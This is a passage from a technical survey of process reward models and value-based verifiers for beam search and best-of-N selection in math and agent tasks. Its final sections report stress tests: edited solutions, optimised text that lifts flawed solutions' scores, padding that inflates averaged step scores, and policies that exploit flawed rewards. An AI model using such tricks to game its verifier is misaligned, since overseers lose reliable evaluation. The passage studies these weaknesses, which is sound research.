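The value of a correct prefix averages over the cases where the next step is correct and where it is wrong. The correct case has the higher value, so the value rises once the policy writes a correct step. After a mistake, each further wrong step leaves fewer chances to recover, so the value keeps falling.

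Suppose a solution has four steps, and the policy stays on track with probability 0.9 at each step and recovers from an error with probability 0.05. If it writes two correct steps and then two wrong ones, the values are:

| Point in the solution | Right-or-wrong label | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | none | 0.68 |
| After step 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.74 |
| After step 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.82 |
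| After step 3 (wrong) | 0 | 0.05 |
| After step 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0.00 |

In the general order given by Theorem 3.5, wrong steps have the lowest Q-values, and the latest wrong step has the lowest of all. The problem alone comes next, followed by the correct steps in the order the policy wrote them. The large gap is between the wrong steps and everything else, because a correct step was expected and raises the Q-value only slightly, while a wrong step lowers it a lot.

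As a check, Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy and ran 32 continuations from each prefix of 256 solutions. The continuations generally reached the right answer more than half the time from correct prefixes and less than 15% of the time from incorrect ones.

### A ranking loss with a margin

PQM's scores are log-odds, so 0 stands for a 50% chance of success. For each correct step c, the loss is

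−log [ exp(Q_c) / (Σ exp(Q_earlier) + Σ exp(Q_wrong + ζ)) ]

The first sum covers c and the correct steps before it, and the second covers all the wrong steps in the same solution. The margin ζ is added to every wrong step's score before the comparison. The problem counts as a correct step with a fixed score of 0. With ζ = 4, a wrong step therefore contributes less than the problem does only if its score is below −4, which corresponds to a success chance of less than 2%.

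PQM fixes the starting score at 0, which gives easy and hard problems the same 50% chance of success, so its outputs are not real probabilities. This does not harm beam search, but it would distort the best-of-K formula.

PQM's training compares steps only within one solution, whereas beam search has to compare steps from different solutions. Li and Li extend the theorem to steps that branch from a shared correct prefix, but their training data contain no such pairs. PQM also learns from the same Math-Shepherd labels as the classifier they compare it with, so its extra information comes entirely from the assumed order. Under that order, any step labelled "correct" should outscore the step before it, even if it only restates the question, so PQM has no obvious way to avoid rewarding filler.

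One of the printed examples shows an advantage of PQM, and another shows where it can still fail. In the first, Llama-3-70B makes a sign error in the fourth step of solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The classifier's score drops only from 0.85 to 0.63, but PQM's drops from 0.48 to 0.004. Beam search could easily keep the faulty prefix if it used the classifier's score, but would be unlikely to keep it if it used PQM's.

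In the other example, the model has already gone wrong and PQM scores its steps at about 1% or less. The model then writes that it has found an integer, which was its goal, and can stop looking. PQM's score jumps to 14%, then falls below 1% on the next line, where the model gives the wrong answer. A wide search could find many such unfounded claims of success.

### Re-ranking results and one beam search

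Most of Li and Li's tests re-rank finished solutions, scoring each by its lowest step. The headline gain of 11.6 percentage points comes from choosing among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of the 500 problems in MATH500:

| Solutions per problem | ORM | Step classifier | PQM, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45.0 | 43.6 | 47.6 |
| 32 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 50.4 |
| 128 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 |

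PQM leads the classifier by only 4.0 points with eight solutions. The lead grows with more solutions because the classifier gets worse while PQM gets better, as we would expect if PQM were harder to exploit. For two weaker generators, however, the classifier also improves as the pool grows, and PQM with ζ = 4 leads it by only 2.6 and 2.0 points at 128 solutions.

The ranking loss doesn't always prevent accuracy from falling as the number of candidates grows. When Li and Li trained PQM on half the data, its accuracy on the Llama solutions fell from 37.4% with eight candidates to 32.6% with 128, below the 37.4% accuracy of a single solution chosen without a verifier. The classifier's accuracy fell further, from 37.6% to 29.0%, so ranking reduced the decline, but PQM needed more data to avoid it.

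The size of the margin matters too. These are the accuracies with 128 solutions:

| Margin ζ | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Li and Li explain that a small margin fails to separate correct steps from wrong ones, while a very large margin obscures the order among the correct steps. Re-ranking solutions by their lowest step score mainly tests the separation, since the lowest score in a flawed solution usually belongs to a wrong step. It is a weaker test of whether the rising order among correct steps is useful.

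Li and Li ran true step-level search only in an appendix, using a beam of 8 on MATH500. With a Llama 8B policy, PQM reached 31.6%, compared with 26.4% for the classifier. With Eurus-7B, the scores were 29.2% and 24.2%. These gains of about 5 points are encouraging, but Li and Li did not test wider beams.

Re-ranking results are a poor substitute for testing a verifier in search. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a verifier trained only on finished solutions with one trained on every prefix. The verifier trained on finished solutions was slightly better at choosing among 128 solutions (31.2% against 30.6%), but much worse at guiding a beam of 8 (45.8% against 56.0%).

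### How noisy a value label is

If a model finishes correctly from a prefix with probability p, the fraction of successes in n independent rollouts has variance

p(1 − p)/n

The variance of a rollout-based value estimate is largest when the true success probability p is 0.5 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. With eight rollouts at p = 0.5, the variance is 0.25/8 = 0.031, which gives a standard deviation of 0.177. About 29% of these estimates differ from p by 0.25 or more. Halving the standard deviation takes 32 rollouts.

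Sun and colleagues found that estimated values are closest to 0.5 early in a solution and move towards 0 or 1 as it proceeds. Labels are therefore noisiest for early steps, where beam search makes choices it can't undo. This noise may partly explain why PRM scores are weak early on.

The verifier's error during search differs from the noise in its training labels because the network can average out some of that noise across similar prefixes. The noise that remains becomes a fixed error on particular kinds of text. More rollouts cannot make up for a weak completer, which *SCAN* (2025) identifies as the main source of wrong step labels.

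### Two attempts to reduce the noise

With eight rollouts, a label can take only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. In the structural-prior method, Sun and colleagues had the network output a probability for each value and used the mean as the score. In one version, they trained only the mean to match the label. In another, they spread each label over neighbouring values with a bell curve as wide as the sampling error, so a label of 4/8 also counted as some evidence for 3/8 and 5/8.

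A later paper, *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), reuses existing rollouts to make value estimates less noisy. A prefix's value is the average value of the prefixes that can follow it, so the next prefix's label is also an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the current prefix's value. The paper's method, ComMCS, takes a weighted average of the two labels, whereas a progress score is the difference between them.

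ComMCS reduces noise only modestly. Sun and colleagues estimate that it makes eight rollouts about as good as ten, which at p = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 0.177 to 0.158. The table shows beam-search accuracy on MATH500 for verifiers built on two models. The beam size, 4 or 8, is the number of continuations sampled per prefix.

| Training method | Qwen, beam 4 | Qwen, beam 8 | DeepSeek, beam 4 | DeepSeek, beam 8 |
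|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted value | 51.8 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| Nine values, mean trained | 52.0 | 56.4 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Nine values, spread-out labels | 51.8 | 56.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Later paper, without ComMCS | not tested | 56.4 | not tested | 46.4 |
| Later paper, with ComMCS | not tested | 57.8 | not tested | 47.2 |

The structural prior made almost no difference to search. ComMCS added 1.4 and 0.8 points, or seven and four problems out of 500. On grade-school problems (GSM8K), it added 0.8 and 0.1 points.

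ComMCS's re-ranking results are more suggestive. Its advantage was larger with 128 solutions than with eight for both verifiers on both benchmarks, rising from 0.4 to 1.6 points in the clearest case. This fits the expectation that less noise should help most when selecting from many solutions, but the differences are tiny, and even without ComMCS, accuracy did not fall as the number of solutions grew.

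One result in the same experiments conflicts with the coverage losses that Yu and colleagues found. On MATH500, beam search returned the right answer for up to 57.8% of problems, while 128 independent solutions from the same generator covered only 49.6%. On GSM8K, beam search reached at most 88.9%, below the coverage of 96.8%. Different sampling settings may explain part of the surprising MATH500 gap. Noise reduction can't be the cause, because the gap also appeared with ordinary labels.

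### When later steps repair a mistake

PQM's training treats everything after the first mistake as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, by Gan, Zhou and colleagues, objects that models often notice and fix their errors. Their method, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and that it repairs an invalid one. If the previous prefix was valid with probability p, the new score is

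p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

Say a prefix scores 0.64 after a doubtful calculation. If the next step redoes the calculation, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.80, the score rises to 0.90. Because the steps form a chain, a label on the final answer can also train the estimates for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues combined such labels with a fifth of the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

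Their beam searches always kept four prefixes and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so sampling more continuations made selection stricter. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the verifiers below all used Qwen3-4B. Gaokao is a set of Chinese university entrance questions, and ProcessBench again tests the ability to find errors.

| Verifier | MATH500 (4 / 8 / 12) | Gaokao (4 / 8 / 12) | ProcessBench |
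|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 62.3 / 59.8 / 61.4 | 52.6 / 53.3 / 52.7 | 56.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | 68.2 / 64.4 / 65.7 | 56.4 / 49.9 / 53.4 | 2.1 |
| Outcome-trained value model | 73.1 / 75.2 / 74.9 | 61.7 / 64.8 / 63.0 | 37.6 |
| RSP | 76.0 / 78.6 / 79.8 | 63.5 / 65.8 / 67.9 | 65.8 |

RSP kept improving as selection became stricter, and its lead over the value model was largest at 12 continuations. With a smaller 1.7B verifier, however, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.5%, then fell to 70.0%, and its final lead over the value model was only half a percentage point. Steady improvement and a larger lead therefore seem to require a capable verifier as well as the new method.

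The plain value model did well with the noisiest labels possible. Each prefix inherits the one final outcome of its solution, so at p = 0.5 the label's standard deviation is 0.5. The pseudo-label PRM instead learned from its own confident predictions on unlabelled steps. Its accuracy on Gaokao fell by 6.5 points between 4 and 8 continuations, then partly recovered. Random label errors can average out over many examples, but a verifier trained on its own mistakes may reinforce them, and a search can find those errors repeatedly.

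Modelling repair accounted for part of RSP's gain. Without it, average beam-search accuracy over the two benchmarks fell from 72.2% to 68.9% at eight continuations. However, each RSP score depends only weakly on the previous one. At the median step, raising the previous score by 0.10 raises the new one by only about 0.01.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, often without clear steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore search over blocks of 4,096 tokens. They cut solutions off at random points, had a small DeepSeek model complete each one a single time, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model to predict the outcome. Their 2.5 million traces provide many labels, each based on one outcome, instead of fewer, more accurate ones.

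The search samples two continuations of each surviving prefix and keeps half of the candidates. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on 120 competition problems with a budget of 256 solutions, using a 1.5B DeepSeek model as the policy. An unweighted majority vote scored 39.7%.

| Scorer | Weighted vote, no search | Search, then weighted vote |
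|---|---|---|
| Their 1.5B value model | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B PRM | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B PRM | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Search added 2.5 points (three problems) with the new value model and almost nothing with the older PRMs, which had not been trained on such long traces. Choosing blocks at random gave worse results than choosing them by value, so the scores helped during the search.

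The best settings relied little on the verifier. Solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the search made only two or three rounds of choices, keeping one of every two candidates each time. Shorter blocks, which mean more rounds, lowered accuracy. Using two continuations per prefix worked better than stricter selection at every budget, and search gave no benefit when the final answer came from the highest-scoring solution instead of a vote. These results are what one would expect if the score is useful but exploitable, although stricter selection also makes the surviving solutions more alike.

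Wang and colleagues report that accuracy kept rising with the budget, but a larger budget only added more prefixes and did not make selection stricter. Search's lead over majority voting also shrank with a stronger policy. The lead was 5.9 points with a 7B model but only 1.4 with a 14B model, where search lost by 7.4 points on one of the four contests. The researchers suspect that the 14B model's reasoning differs too much from the value model's training data.

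### Fewer errors under harder search

Better value estimates have clearly raised average accuracy. The evidence that they make search harder to exploit is weaker and comes mainly from PQM's re-ranking of Llama solutions and RSP's results with the 4B verifier. In both cases the curve improved as selection became harder, but the effect weakened or disappeared with less training data or a smaller verifier. None of these experiments included a progress score, so they can't show which approach protects search better.

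ComMCS cuts the noise variance of labels by roughly a fifth. For a verifier whose quality gap is twice its noise, the same cut in the verifier's noise variance would move the turning point from about 8 candidates to about 13, according to the formula from Dalal and colleagues. The real shift is probably smaller, because label noise is only one source of verifier error.

Joo and Klabjan likewise expect lower bias and noise to help without removing the failure, because selection amplifies whatever errors remain.

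*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search does badly even with a value function that has no estimation error, unless the beam is exponentially wide. In a simpler example, one first step always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Their average values are 1 and 0.5, so a narrow search drops the second step, the only route to the 10.

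This problem can arise only when rewards vary in size, so it doesn't affect tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. In tasks that give partial credit, a narrow beam search can discard the path to the best result even when its estimates of average reward are accurate.

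## Promise and progress scores for agents

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness. Their example is that an agent can often press the back button after clicking the wrong link, whereas a wrong line of algebra stays in the solution. They also describe necessary detours, such as when an agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment, which looks like a move away from the goal.

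In principle, Q-values can account for both mistakes that can be undone and steps that make progress. If an agent has a 40% chance of success, a wrong click it can undo might lower that only to 38%, while opening the login page would raise it. A detour lowers the chance more when fewer actions remain. In Xi and colleagues' tests, WebShop, a simulated online shop, allows six actions, so a wrong click and going back use a third of them.

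These Q-values are harder to estimate for agents than for mathematics. Rollouts require running the agent repeatedly from the same point, and Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, note that irreversible actions such as sending an email or deleting a file prevent such repetition. Step-level search also tries several actions from one state, so it needs an environment that it can copy or reset.

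Other sources of step scores are not yet reliable. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated exact Q-values for FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, and training on them helped agents that had few moves. They had no exact values for more realistic tool-use tasks, where even GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge did not give consistently good step scores.

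### How AgentPRM learns progress

AgentPRM, which takes its idea of progress from PAVs, is a single network that predicts the Q-value of each action. Xi and colleagues call this prediction the action's promise. They train the network with two losses, where M_t is its prediction for action t and Q̂_t is the label:

- Value loss: ½(M_t − Q̂_t)²
- Progress loss: ½[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

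The total loss is the value loss plus β times the progress loss, with β set to 1. The method assumes that the environment always responds to an action the same way, so the difference between adjacent Q-values is the advantage, as in mathematics.

The progress loss affects which errors the network makes when it can't match every label. It adds no new target, since a network that matched every label would bring both losses to zero. Suppose the labels for three actions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. One network predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which is always 0.1 too high. Another predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, so its errors are the same size but alternate between too high and too low. The value loss adds up to 0.015 for both networks, but the progress loss is zero for the first and 0.04 for the second.

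Training therefore favors errors that persist along a trajectory, which could help a search, though Xi and colleagues don't make this argument. All the candidates in a beam start from the same task, so an error that has persisted from the start shifts all their scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged. A sudden false jump in score can rank a bad action above a sound one, and the progress loss penalizes such jumps. The loss protects less against an overestimate that appears after two candidates have diverged and then persists, because it penalizes the error only at the step where it appears.

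To get labels without rollouts from every step, Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete trajectories per task and use temporal-difference estimates. These combine the trajectory's outcome with the network's own predictions for later actions. If later values are not discounted and the outcome counts as the value of the last action, the label for an action n steps before the end is

Q̂_t = (1 − λ)[M_t + λM_{t+1} + … + λ^(n−1)M_{t+n−1}] + λ^n · outcome

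With the chosen λ of 0.95, the label for an action five steps before the end gives 77% of the weight to the outcome and 23% to the network's predictions. The predictions reduce the noise from a single lucky or unlucky ending, but they also feed the network's current errors back into its labels.

### Widening an agent's beam

Xi and colleagues tested beam search with 0.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models on three simulated tasks. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that fits an instruction. In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items from available materials. The search kept 2, 4 or 8 prefixes and sampled that many actions from each, so selection became stricter as the beam widened, from one candidate in two to one in eight. The PAV searches always kept one in three.

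They compared AgentPRM with an ORM and with a process value model (PVM), which predicts promise only. The cells give results for the 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 settings, as average reward for BabyAI and success rate for the others:

| Policy and task | ORM | PVM (promise only) | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, WebShop | 19.5 / 18.5 / 8.0 | 30.0 / 50.0 / 57.5 | 30.5 / 51.5 / 62.5 |
| 0.5B, BabyAI | 73.8 / 74.9 / 78.8 | 84.6 / 86.5 / 88.1 | 82.9 / 87.7 / 90.4 |
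| 0.5B, TextCraft | 25.7 / 24.7 / 27.8 | 25.7 / 26.8 / 26.8 | 28.8 / 29.9 / 32.9 |
| 3B, WebShop | 51.0 / 59.0 / 57.0 | 50.5 / 59.0 / 54.5 | 61.0 / 72.5 / 76.0 |
| 3B, BabyAI | 83.9 / 83.5 / 83.7 | 72.7 / 84.9 / 89.1 | 84.4 / 89.6 / 89.8 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 38.1 / 41.2 / 43.3 | 39.1 / 40.2 / 44.3 | 47.4 / 51.5 / 56.7 |

The 3B WebShop row looks like the pattern the safety claim predicts. The promise-only scorer (PVM) improves and then declines, while AgentPRM keeps improving and finishes 21.5 points ahead. With 100 test tasks, the difference between two independent success rates in this range has a standard error of about 7 points, so the final gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the PVM's 4.5-point drop could easily be. This is also the only row in which the PVM does worse at 8×8 than at 4×4.

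The change in AgentPRM's lead over the PVM is better evidence. The lead is larger at 8×8 than at 2×2 in five of the six rows. With the 0.5B model, AgentPRM is half a point ahead on WebShop and 1.7 points behind on BabyAI at 2×2, but leads by 5.0 and 2.3 points at 8×8. The exception is BabyAI with the 3B model, where the lead shrinks from 11.7 points to 0.7, perhaps because both scorers are close to the best achievable reward.

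The pattern is weaker in mathematics. On GSM8K, all three scorers improved with each increase in width. AgentPRM's lead over the PVM grew only from 2.6 to 2.8 points with the 0.5B model and from 1.5 to 2.2 points with the 3B model. With the 3B model at 8×8, the ORM came within 0.5 points of AgentPRM.

A verifier suited to the task may be enough to make accuracy rise steadily with the search budget. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports beam searches for data-analysis agents at three increasing budgets. With a 72B mathematics PRM, accuracy went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4%, a drop that the researchers attribute to reward hacking. With DataPRM, a verifier built for data analysis, it rose from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9%. Because a mathematics verifier is poorly suited to data analysis, DataPRM's better fit could explain the difference without any contribution from progress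 scoring.

### Labels, losses and the score used in search

AgentPRM uses progress in training, but its search ranks candidates by predicted Q-value alone. The results are therefore evidence about this way of training value estimates, not about whether rewarding recent progress during search makes it safer. Combining this training with a progress reward during search might work well, because subtracting successive value estimates removes most noise when errors persist from step to step, and AgentPRM's progress loss encourages such errors.

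The comparison with the PVM also changes both the labels and the loss. The PVM copies a trajectory's final reward to every action in it, while AgentPRM uses temporal-difference labels and adds the progress loss. The cleanest evidence that the progress loss helps comes from an ablation in which Xi and colleagues removed only that loss, and performance on the agent tasks dropped with every sampling strategy they used.

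A comparison of labelling methods suggests that labels matter a lot too. Xi and colleagues trained another scorer on Math-Shepherd's hard labels, using 16 rollouts from each step, and tested it with the 3B policy on WebShop:

| Scorer | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| PVM, outcome copied to every action | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Scorer with rollout labels | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| AgentPRM, temporal-difference labels | 72.5 | 76.0 |

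The scorer with rollout labels also improved as the beam widened. Xi and colleagues leave it unclear whether its training included the progress loss. If it did not, better labels alone account for 16 points of the 21.5-point gap between the PVM and AgentPRM at 8×8. AgentPRM's lead over the rollout-label scorer changed little with width, from 5.0 to 5.5 points on WebShop, 2.0 to 1.5 on BabyAI and 4.4 to 3.3 on mathematics. Training scorers with each combination of label and loss, and testing each with wider beams, would show whether the labels or the loss make the search more robust.

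Oh and colleagues later reproduced AgentPRM with a 7B Qwen2.5 model and used it to choose among eight finished WebShop trajectories for each task. The chosen trajectories succeeded on 33 of 100 tasks, while the eight candidates averaged 31 and a perfect selector would have reached 45. The experiment involved no step-level search, so this modest gain does not contradict the beam-search results. The verifier was also trained on a fine-tuned agent's trajectories, so the candidates may have differed from its training data.

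### Reading progress from two checkpoints

Oh and colleagues propose a score that requires no verifier training. They divide an action's probability under a model trained by reinforcement learning by its probability under the reference model that the training started from. They call the logarithm of this ratio the *progress advantage*.

The idea relies on a common form of training, which rewards a model for good results and penalises it for moving away from the reference. At each state s, the best policy π maximises

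Σ_a π(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

Here β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the β in AgentPRM's loss, and Q is the expected future reward after action a, minus any later penalties. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the optimal policy

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

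β log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Substituting this into the quantity being maximised gives β log Z(s). This is the most the policy can achieve from s, so it is the state's value V(s). The right-hand side is therefore the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to take two actions with Q-values of 0.8 and 0.4, and β is 0.2. The optimal policy takes the better action 88% of the time. Its log-ratios, multiplied by β, are +0.11 for the better action and −0.29 for the worse one. These scores differ by 0.40, the same as the Q-values. We can rank the actions without knowing β, because it multiplies every log-ratio equally.

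This advantage differs slightly from the one that PAVs use. V(s) includes the penalty, so the trained policy's own actions score above zero on average, by about 0.07 in the example. Adding up the scores along a trajectory therefore tends to favor longer trajectories. Oh and colleagues consider averaging the scores over tokens as one way to avoid this.

Earlier work derived similar results for plain text generation, where adding a token has only one possible outcome. *From r to Q\** (2024) sets out this token-by-token framework. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses the ratio in a tree search and restates the result that the ratio equals the change in value from one prefix to the next. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses log-ratios as step rewards when training agents.

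An agent's environment can respond unpredictably. A flight search might return a cheap ticket or an error message, so the value of the next state depends partly on luck. Oh and colleagues show that the ratio still equals the advantage, because Q averages over the possible responses. The score therefore reflects the decision to search, and a lucky result doesn't raise it. As a result, the scores along a trajectory no longer add up to its total change in value.

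### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a policy that is exactly optimal for the penalised objective, a β above zero, and the same reference that was used in training, which must give every action a nonzero probability. Oh and colleagues mostly paired public final models with their base models, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so the ratio also reflects other changes made between the two checkpoints, such as learning a chat format. They acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test whether a public model is close to optimal.

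Many training methods clip each update instead of using an explicit penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that these methods qualify too, because a policy whose probability ratios all stay within 1 ± ε of the reference can diverge from it by only about ε²/2. But a policy that stays this close to the reference may still lack the exponential form that makes the ratio an advantage. Clipping also usually limits each update relative to the previous policy, so the policy can move far from the original reference over many updates.

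Evidence from Zhu and colleagues casts doubt on the optimality assumption. They compared a Qwen3-4B model's actions in the same states before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of states in a multi-turn coding task. Where training lowered the average, it must have shifted probability towards worse actions, so the ratio would tend to favor those actions. In states that followed a deliberately introduced error, the trained model did better 65.7% and 67.3% of the time, so the ratio may be a better guide to recovery than to ordinary steps. The comparison doesn't match the theorem exactly, because the FrozenLake scores assume perfect play after each action.

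### Choosing among eight finished trajectories

Oh and colleagues' main search test was best-of-8, on four benchmarks. BFCLv4 tests sequences of tool calls, AgentDojo covers office, banking and travel tasks, and the airline part of τ²-bench simulates customer service. In the table, "greedy" is one attempt without random sampling, and "perfect selector" is the coverage of the eight attempts:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Average of the eight | Progress advantage | Perfect selector |
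|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B, BFCLv4 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemma4-4B, WebShop | 32.0 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemma4-4B, AgentDojo | 48.5 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Gemma4-4B, airline | 34.0 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, BFCLv4 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AgentDojo | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

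Progress advantage always beat the average candidate, and across the benchmarks it closed about half the gap to a perfect selector. The best trained verifier, a 14B model trained on mathematical reasoning, hardly improved on the average candidate. Using progress advantage to choose among eight attempts beat a single greedy attempt on WebShop and the airline tasks, matched it on BFCLv4, and did worse on AgentDojo.

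These figures are optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into a trajectory score and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. Each combination paired a token rule with a step rule, such as an average or a minimum. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so choosing the best of 25 results could by itself add several points. With one fixed rule, the method still ranked first of eight on average, but its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. That rule was also the one that had ranked best on the same test results. The paper describes it inconsistently, as the average token and highest step in the text but as the last token and last step in a table caption.

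On 100 WebShop tasks, progress advantage succeeded on 35 and the reproduced AgentPRM on 33. This difference is too small to show that either is better.

In a smaller experiment with a much larger pool of attempts, Oh and colleagues could use the true reference. They trained a 3B model on two puzzle games, then chose one of 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions. On Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, using the true reference led to a successful choice every time. Using the base model instead, as most outsiders would have to, beat random selection by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail, every reference helped but fell far short of a perfect selector. The Sokoban result shows that the score can still work when choosing from many attempts, at least on a simple game with the true reference.

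None of these tests used the score to decide which unfinished trajectories to keep, and its usefulness early on varied by task. On airline tasks, successful and failed conversations had different average scores from the start. On the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the two groups had similar average scores until the very end, so the score would have given a beam search little help with most of its choices.

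### What a trained policy's preferences might reward

The ratio may partly reflect which model's style a trajectory resembles. Zhu and colleagues summed log-ratios over whole trajectories on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Successful trajectories from the trained model reached about 228, compared with 26 for successful ones from the base model. Success alone can't explain this difference. In best-of-8, all the candidates come from one model, but the score could still favor those closest to that model's trained style.

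Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that rewards based on log-ratios rely more on superficial wording than rewards from a separate output layer. The log-ratio rewards were often less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated responses, but equally or more accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The models in these tests had learned from preferences between responses, and none was an agent. If the same weakness affects agents, a wide search could find a poor action that scores well because of its wording.

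A further risk can be inferred from the derivation, though Oh and colleagues did not test it. The Q in the formula measures whatever reward the developers used in training. If a policy has learned to exploit flaws in that reward, as policies trained on process rewards sometimes do, training will have made the exploiting actions more likely than they were under the reference policy. The ratio will then score those actions highly, even if it recovers the advantage exactly, and a wider search will find more of them.

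## Stress tests: adversarial inputs and training against step scores

Beam search is a limited test of a verifier because it can only choose among steps that the base policy proposes. Researchers have run harder tests by altering the text of a solution to see whether the score follows the quality of the reasoning, or by training the policy against the verifier. Most of the verifiers they tested were ordinary PRMs, so the implications for progress scores are partly inferred.

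### Edited solutions and optimised text

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of three public PRMs under increasing pressure, from simple edits to text optimised to raise the score to reinforcement learning. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that predict the chance of success. The third was the Qwen 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues built to judge whether steps are correct. A solution's score was its last step score for the Skywork models and its lowest step score for Qwen.

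The first test used edits by GPT-4o. Some preserved the meaning of a solution, and the score should ignore those. Others made the solution wrong or irrelevant, and the score should fall sharply. The table gives average changes for the two 7B models:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
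| False assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored the harmless edits, but each missed some of the harmful ones. It is hard to say which handled an unrelated question better, because these averages contradict the main text, which describes Skywork's score as typically falling by about 0.8 and Qwen's as barely moving.

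Tiwari and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. Changing the numbers in the question lowered the solution's score by 0.85 points with Qwen, even though the solution was as fluent as before.

In the second test, an optimiser searched for short pieces of text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 optimised tokens, the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight held-out solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The headline result of scores above 0.9 for flawed reasoning therefore comes from one small model and only eight solutions.

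Qwen's resistance may be partly due to the use of the lowest step score, as the researchers suggest. But the optimiser also failed to raise Qwen's score on the solutions it was working on, where the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The attack was therefore weak, and a better one might succeed.

Subtracting the previous score would not have protected the small Skywork model, because the added text makes the score jump suddenly and a progress score counts that jump as progress. Suppose a PAV's network made the same error on one solution, raising its score from 0.305 to 0.924 in one step. With a best-of-4 prover and α = 0.5, the effective reward would be 1.04, while a sound prefix whose score stayed at 0.924 would get only 0.924.

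### What an archive of failures can certify

A single attack tends to find many versions of one weakness. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (August 2026), Shihab and Afrin tried to collect different kinds of weakness. They started from correct solutions to grade-school problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong while raising the PRM's score. They grouped the edits into five types and five sizes, and kept the worst failure found for each of the 25 combinations.

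The method of combining step scores mattered most. When a solution's score was the average of Qwen's step scores, the search found 44 successful edits, affecting 17% of the problems, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. When the score was the lowest step score, the search found one. The successful edits all worked by padding the solution with extra steps. If four steps average 0.70 and four more average 0.95, the overall average rises by 0.125, even if the added steps do nothing to solve the problem. Adding steps without changing the existing ones can't raise the lowest score.

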